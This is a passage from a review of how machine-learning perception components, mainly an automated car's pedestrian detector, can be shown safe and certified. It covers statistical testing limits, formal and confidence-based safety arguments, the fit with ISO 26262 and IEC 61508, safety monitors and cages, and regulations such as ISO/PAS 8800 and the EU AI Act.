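Even if a test set met all four conditions, its size would limit what it could show. As an illustration, suppose that a detector passes 383 tests without a failure, that the tests are independent, and that they represent the conditions of use. (The number is borrowed from the Munich images, but Burton and colleagues did not run this test.) If the true failure rate is p, the probability of passing n such tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

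p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 383 tests the bound is about 0.78%, almost eight times the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the braking example. To show a rate below that limit with the same confidence, the detector must pass about 2,995 tests without a failure. If it fails once, the required number of tests rises to about 4,740.

A good detector can easily fail such a test. One that misses 1 in 2,000 pedestrians, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a miss. A larger test is less likely to reject it. With 50,000 tests, as in the braking example, the detector can miss up to 38 pedestrians and still meet the target. But if the developers correct the model after a failure, they need new images for the next run.

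Independence is the easiest condition to break. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, during which the car may pass only a few people. If the detector finds a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably find the same person in the next, so these frames amount to far fewer than 2,995 independent tests.

### Proving that the conclusion follows

One way to make the argument stricter is to translate its claims into formal logic and have a computer check whether the conclusion follows. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, WAISE 2022) does this for a small part of pedestrian detection.

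Cheng and colleagues first replaced intersection over union, the usual measure of how well a detector places its boxes. It divides the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share by the total area they cover. A predicted box that cuts off a tenth of the pedestrian but includes nothing outside the labelled box scores 0.9. One that contains the whole pedestrian but is twice as large as the labelled box scores only 0.5, yet it is safer if the car steers clear of the predicted box and leaves no extra margin. They therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

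To achieve this, they enlarge every box that the network produces. In their example, the worst errors in the training images require boxes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, so the system applies those factors to every detection in use. The goal is that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian in the operational design domain. The first version of the argument had two premises:

- The training data are a faithful approximation of the operational design domain.
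- In every training image, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian's label.

The goal does not follow from these premises alone. Using PVS, a program for constructing and checking proofs, Cheng and colleagues could derive it only after adding two more. One was the geometric rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The other was that the label in every training image contains the pedestrian. This second premise is a substantial claim about the labellers' accuracy. If a labeller left out an outstretched arm, an enlarged box could cover the label completely and still leave the arm in space that the car treats as free.

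The proof's first premise is extremely strong, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In its formal version, anything that holds for the network's output on all training images must also hold on all images in use, for every property and every function of the image. One such function distinguishes training images from new ones, so the premise, taken literally, can be true only if the car never encounters a new image. The proof shows exactly which further claims the argument needs, but it assumes that results generalise from the sample instead of establishing that they do. Cheng and colleagues list a weaker, measurable version of this premise as future work.

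The method also doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian completely, because there is no box to enlarge. A box almost twice as wide can reach into the car's path when the person does not, so the method could cause more false alarms, which the goal does not cover.

The missing premise can also make the calculated confidence in the goal too high. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and an uncommitted remainder, and provides rules for combining evidence. An assessor who is fully confident in the two original premises might use those rules to calculate full confidence in the goal, even though those premises don't imply the goal. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a result is only an upper bound. Some versions of the theory let the assessor reduce the result to allow for premises that may be missing, but somebody has to decide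 by how much.

### Putting a number on doubt about the data

Subjective logic, which builds on Dempster-Shafer theory and probability, can also make the inference stricter. In the WAISE paper *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use it to form opinions about a model's properties and the associated evidence, then combine these opinions to judge how much confidence the evidence justifies. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024), from a different conference, sets out the arithmetic for a related method.

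An opinion has a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional setting that makes uncertainty high when there is little evidence. A fourth number, the base rate, determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards success in a single estimate. It is usually 0.5.

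For the illustrative 383 tests without a failure, belief b is about 0.995, disbelief d is 0 and uncertainty u is about 0.005. Half of the uncertainty counts as possible failure, so the expected failure rate is about 0.26%. If an assessor's belief that the test data can be trusted is only 0.9, Herd and Burton's rule multiplies the original belief and disbelief by 0.9 and moves the rest into uncertainty. This gives b = 0.895, d = 0 and u = 0.105, and the expected failure rate rises twentyfold to about 5.2%.

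Herd and Burton show how to derive a discount such as 0.9 from measurements. Their network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a rate of 98%. They discounted this for errors in the network's own confidence scores and recommended assuming 94% at most. They then varied the assumed share of the operational design domain that the data cover. At 99% coverage the lower end of their range was 91%, and at 90% coverage it was 70%.

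Discounts based on measurements are better than invented ones, but it is unclear whether they reflect how much to distrust a test result. Data that cover 90% of the listed combinations of weather, light and road surface do not necessarily justify 90% trust in the result. The missing 10% might never occur on the road, or it might contain most of the dangerous situations. Herd and Burton say that further empirical work must establish how well their results capture the real statistical uncertainty. *CUBICS (2026)*, also from outside WAISE, applies subjective logic to estimates of performance in particular situations, which would at least keep estimates for low sun separate from those for ordinary daylight.

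Without counts, the numbers have to come from expert judgement. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend the calculation to a whole safety argument, including the links between claims. In their example, they set the belief that each link holds to 0.95. Even with perfect evidence at the bottom, belief in the top goal is only 0.86, entirely because of those chosen values. They also point out that several combination rules require independent evidence, but in practice different measurements often use the same data set or model.

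In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. The traffic-sign example has the same weakness, since nobody compared the cautious 94% with the network's performance on real roads.

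The calculations can still help engineers decide what to work on next. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests assigning deliberately exaggerated values to the claims in an unfinished safety case, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, then changing them to see which have the most effect. In the example with 383 tests, the assessor's belief that the data can be trusted matters far more than the number of tests. If that belief is 0.9, three million further tests without a failure would reduce the expected failure rate only from 5.2% to 5.0%. Getting the rate below 0.1% would require a belief above 0.998, however many tests the detector passed.

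## Whether a machine learning component can be certified

Certification is formal confirmation by an authorised body that a product meets a standard or rule. For the pedestrian detector, this could mean that an assessor confirms the developers built and tested it as a standard requires, or that a transport authority approves the whole car for public roads. The authority might approve a car whose detector meets no safety standard if another part of the car prevents the detector's mistakes from hurting anyone. A good safety case is not itself certification of either kind. It may persuade an assessor, but an assessor checking against a standard can still refuse a product because a required test report is missing, and some approval rules don't require a safety case.

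### Why the older standards fit badly

Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well the driver could keep control and how severe the injuries could be. These grades determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, which sets how strict development and testing must be. D is the strictest, and below A the company's normal quality management is enough. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research, held six workshops with car industry experts in Sweden and concluded that much of the standard conflicts with the nature of neural networks.

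One conflict concerns structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have run. Two tests of the brake controller, one with an obstacle inside the stopping distance and one with an obstacle outside it, run both branches of the code. A branch that no test reaches may contain a function that nobody intended. A neural network has very few branches and performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a single randomly chosen image can achieve high coverage, as Thomas and Conrad (2025) point out in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*. A tester could report nearly full coverage without having tested the network on an image of a pedestrian.

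Conventional standards also call for engineers to trace each piece of code to the requirement it implements, which they cannot do for a neural network's parameters. Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many very small domains, each with its own requirement, training data and test cases. This would partly restore the link between requirements and tests, but it would not make structural coverage meaningful. They think a component developed this way might reach the equivalent of normal quality management, or perhaps an initial safety integrity level, but most safety-critical uses need a higher level.

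A hazard gets a lower grade if the driver can easily prevent an accident. That reduction doesn't apply to a driverless car, so its functions may need a stricter level than the same functions in an ordinary car.

ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems with levels from 1 to 4. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads two tables in IEC 61508 as advising against AI at level 2 or above, because AI can make a design harder to understand, predict and test. According to the same paper, ISO 26262 was the only safety standard that allowed AI, and only because it did not mention AI. Even if no rule forbids a neural network, an assessor still has to decide what should replace the code inspection.

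At the first WAISE in 2018, Schirmer and colleagues considered the problem for unmanned aircraft. Borg's team summarises a NASA report that shows why certification is difficult in aviation. Regulators expect requirements that completely describe the system's behaviour, pass criteria for every test, detailed design records and a design they can follow. AI software often comes from open-source communities that kept no such records, and engineers struggle to reconstruct them. Aviation also sets very low limits on failure, which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) puts at about one failure in a billion hours for the most critical functions.

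### New levels or a written argument

One response is to keep the grades and change what each grade requires. Diemert, Millet and colleagues proposed such grades for AI in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (WAISE 2023). *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which is not a WAISE paper, argues for the general idea. Engineers set a safety integrity level according to what happens if the control system behaves wrongly, so they already treat the system as a black box for this purpose. If missing a pedestrian is equally dangerous whether a network or ordinary code does it, both should get the same level. A standards committee could then write new tables of development and testing measures for networks.

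Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that such tables would hardly work. The new measures should be as effective for networks as the existing measures are for conventional software at the same level, but nobody has defined how effective the existing measures are. The standards give target failure rates for safety functions, but engineers apply them only to random hardware faults. They treat all software faults as systematic, meaning caused by mistakes in development.

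Adler and Klaes also doubt that networks could meet the required failure rates. At level 4, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Models for common classification tasks usually misclassify between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs, even after developers apply many of the usual improvements. The gap is between a factor of 10 and a factor of 10,000. These rates aren't quite comparable, because a car may see the same pedestrian in dozens of video frames and can still brake in time if the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame.

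Level 4 is also the hardest case. Thomas and Conrad report that analyses of automated train driving assigned level 1 to some functions and level 3 only in exceptional cases. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a failure in 1% of demands acceptable for its perception system. This target is less lax than it sounds, because a train takes so long to stop that, according to one study, only 30% of collisions with obstacles are avoidable even with a human driver in good visibility. Some networks could meet it. The objection about unmeasured effectiveness is harder to answer, since it applies at every level. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds the objection that engineers cannot quantify the novel failures of AI-based systems as they do the failures of control equipment, which makes it difficult to decide what risk is tolerable.

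Adler and Klaes propose that companies write an assurance case instead of following a table. The company first shows that conventional software could hardly do the job and that the rest of the system limits the damage from the model's mistakes. It then argues that the model is safe enough, using a numerical target and a duty to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonable. A written argument can expose assumptions that a checklist would miss. For instance, an infrared camera can find a worker only if the worker's body heat is detectable through clothing, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear. After installation, the company can measure whether such assumptions hold.

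An assurance case is harder to assess than a checklist, which can also be faster and cheaper. Adler and Klaes discussed their proposal with people from industry, accident insurers and standards committees, and found no objective criteria for deciding when an argument is good enough, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same document. A complete argument also requires suppliers to reveal designs they would rather keep secret, and very few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to review it.

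Three years later, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*. Researchers had not agreed on a structure for these arguments, and evidence for the value of safety cases in general was weak. Even an argument that followed published guidance, such as AMLAS, might not satisfy an assessor. Wolny's team proposed developing one detailed example in public, so that engineers could collect counterarguments and replies to them. This might give auditors a shared reference, but they could agree about one machine and still disagree about how much evidence another needs.

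### Judging the vehicle as a driver

At WAISE in 2018, Li and colleagues asked whether authorities could issue driving licences to autonomous vehicles. As with a human driver, the examiner would judge only how the car drives, and so would not need to interpret its neural network.

A short driving test is informative about a person because the examiner can assume, for example, that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. A neural network may not, so the examiner would need far more tests. A software update can also change how the system drives after it has passed, so the examiner would have to decide which updates require a new test.

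Automated vehicles have not yet driven far enough for their records to show much about fatal accidents. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies were then claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. At the average human rate, the chance of driving three million miles without a death is about 96%, so a record without deaths over that distance is very weak evidence of safety. Property damage and injuries are more common and so provide evidence sooner, but it is unclear how well they predict deaths.

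The comparison with human drivers is also easy to get wrong. A new robotaxi on empty city streets in good weather should have fewer accidents than an average driver in a 12-year-old car who sometimes drives at dusk or in snow. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies about fivefold with road type alone. An automated car's good record may also be due to a conventional emergency brake. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one automated driving feature that estimated an 11% higher crash rate with the feature on than with it off, even though cars with the feature did much better than the national average.

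At WAISE 2023 Koopman and Widen proposed comparing the software with a reasonable driver instead, an approach Koopman (2023) summarises in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*. The law would treat the software as a "computer driver", hold it to the same standard of negligence as a human, and make the manufacturer responsible for any harm the software's negligence causes. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen describe the standard as the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. A court could apply this standard without understanding the network.

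Under this standard, a good average safety record does not excuse a particular act. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. A human driver could not defend running a stop sign by pointing to years of careful driving. In slides, Koopman (2024) applies the same reasoning to an accident involving a Cruise robotaxi. The car accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk when it was predictable that another car would hit that person, and later moved with the pedestrian underneath it. Cruise's accident rate does not affect whether either act was negligent.

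However, a court applies this standard after someone has been hurt, whereas an assessor has to decide before the car goes on sale. Engineers can turn some of the standard into requirements, such as never moving off with a person under the car, but they cannot list everything a reasonable driver would do. The standard also concerns the whole car, so finding that the car drives carefully would not certify the pedestrian detector. Koopman and Widen do not offer it as a replacement for certification. Their criteria for an acceptably safe vehicle also include conformity with industry safety standards and an overall risk no higher than that of human drivers.

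### Making the system tolerate mistakes

In a position paper at WAISE 2024, Zoppi, Khokhar and two colleagues argued for classifiers that reject doubtful predictions. The rest of the system then receives no answer instead of a wrong one, and engineers can plan for a missing answer. Zoppi and Khokhar (2025) develop the point in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, arguing against designing or evaluating a classifier in isolation.

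Suppose a car's image classifier gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong. A rejection mechanism discards 90 of the wrong answers but also 300 correct ones. Only 10 wrong answers now reach the rest of the car, but it has to cope with 390 missing ones, perhaps by slowing down or relying on another sensor. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) tried nine designs of this kind on image and tabular data in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, and showed that they could reject most misclassifications. The best design depended on how many missing answers the system could tolerate.

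The mechanism fails when the classifier is confident and wrong. Borg and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of why this happens. Many classifiers are least confident about inputs near the boundary between two classes, so a rule based on confidence catches doubtful cases there. But in regions with few training examples, distance from the boundary is a poor guide to whether the classifier is right. A detector that has seen almost no wheelchair users could be confident that there is no pedestrian. The system needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

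Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a conference paper from outside the WAISE series, would go further and design the system so that its safety does not depend on the network. They argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, a limit that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also stress in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Where people need such confidence, engineers must also understand how the system works inside. Developers could use only networks they understand, but this might exclude the most capable ones. Winther and Fredriksen point out that people often want AI for reasons other than safety, such as smoother driving, and that conventional equipment can then keep the system safe.

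#### A detector with an independent safety function

Suppose the car has a separate emergency brake that uses radar and a few simple rules, and the camera network only decides how the car slows down in normal traffic. If the network misses a pedestrian, the emergency brake stops the car. The safety case has to show that the emergency brake works well enough and that the network cannot interfere with it, for example by overloading a shared computer. It does not need an estimate of how many pedestrians the network misses.

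Winther and Fredriksen also keep the older control program and add a monitor that selects either the network or the older program in every control cycle, so that the network seldom triggers the emergency brake. They regard frequent triggering as a problem of reliability, not safety. That is fair for a nuclear reactor that shuts down or a railway signal that turns red. On a busy road, however, sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, as the experts in Borg's workshops noted, so the network's behaviour still affects safety.

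Borg and colleagues describe a proposal for a "safety cage" that can fit ISO 26262. The cage is a simple mechanism that monitors the sensors and takes over when the car is about to leave its safe operating range. Developers would build the cage to a high integrity level and the complex driving function under normal quality management. An authority could then approve the car even though its neural network had no safety grade of its own.

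All of this requires the simple function to be good enough. A radar system with fixed rules can brake for an object in the car's path but is much less suited to judging whether a person on the pavement is about to step out. Adler and Klaes observe that traditional protective functions are simple and take little account of the situation, which often makes a machine needlessly slow. Winther and Fredriksen themselves name autonomous driving as a case where certain AI models may be the only realistic option.

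#### A detector without one

If there is no independent safety function, Winther and Fredriksen rely on the monitor and the older control program to keep the system safe. The safety case must then support three claims:

- The monitor notices that the system is leaving its defined limits and hands over control before it becomes unsafe.
- The older program can avoid danger from that point.
- Neither the network nor the monitor can stop the older program from doing so.

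They consider this workable if the system changes slowly enough. A chemical process that heats up over several minutes gives the monitor time to act, but a car does not. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the monitor has about 0.2 seconds to notice the danger, switch programs and apply the brakes.

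If the camera network is the only part of the car that can detect pedestrians, neither the monitor nor the older program can tell when it misses one. Nobody could then support the first two claims, and the safety case would again depend on evidence about the network itself, including the thousands of independent tests needed to show a low failure rate.

Thomas and Conrad list other arrangements, such as two different networks whose answers the system compares or merges. If each network misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only once in 10,000 cases. Two networks trained on images without low sun may well fail together when the sun is low, so a company that claims the 1 in 10,000 rate has to show that the errors are independent.

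### What the rules require

Standards bodies and lawmakers have adopted parts of several of these positions. The main documents, which Wolny and colleagues compared in early 2025, differ on whether a company should write a safety case.

| Document | Subject | Place of the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronic systems in road vehicles | Recommended |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Central |
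| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | Central |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Autonomous systems in any industry | Central |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor, TS 22440 | AI and functional safety in any industry | None |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, with special duties for high-risk ones | Not among the listed duties |

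ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262. It addresses the risk that an AI component causes unsafe behaviour because its outputs are inadequate, its developers made a mistake or its hardware fails. An assessor can use UL 4600 to check that the resulting safety case is reasonably complete, and the company can cite its compliance with ISO 26262 in the argument.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, is closer to the idea of graded levels. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. The draft sorted AI by the type of technology and by how directly it could affect a safety function. KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, objected in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that this scheme ignores the actual risk from the whole system. For example, a network in a slow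 warehouse cart's safety function could fall into the same class as one in a fast car's.

In aviation, a joint European and American committee has been writing a process standard, ED-324 or ARP6983. Pai (2023), in the mailing-list post *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, described the first version as limited to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use. The committee wants regulators to accept compliance with the standard as one way to meet their rules. It was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by January 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's own guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases when Adler and Klaes examined it in 2022. Thomas and Conrad describe an alternative to detailed process rules, in which the developer argues that the system's makers correctly understood what it should do, that it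 does this, and that it does nothing else that is unacceptable.

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the product rules require an independent body to assess it. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep records, inform users, provide for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Documentation of this work could supply much of the evidence for a safety case, but Wolny and colleagues find no argument in the law or its explanatory text for why meeting these duties would make a system safe.

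For machinery, the outcome can depend on whether a suitable standard has been written. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires independent assessment of safety components that keep learning in use. A detector that protects workers from a machine but stops learning once sold may still need independent assessment if no officially recognised European standard covers it. It would then be high-risk under the AI Act. Wolny and colleagues explain that the same detector falls into a lower class with fewer duties if a suitable standard exists.

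Assessors also need a workable procedure. Practical certification schemes are still scarce, according to a 2025 white paper by Gruber, Schmid and colleagues on the testing company TÜV Austria's audit catalogue for machine learning.
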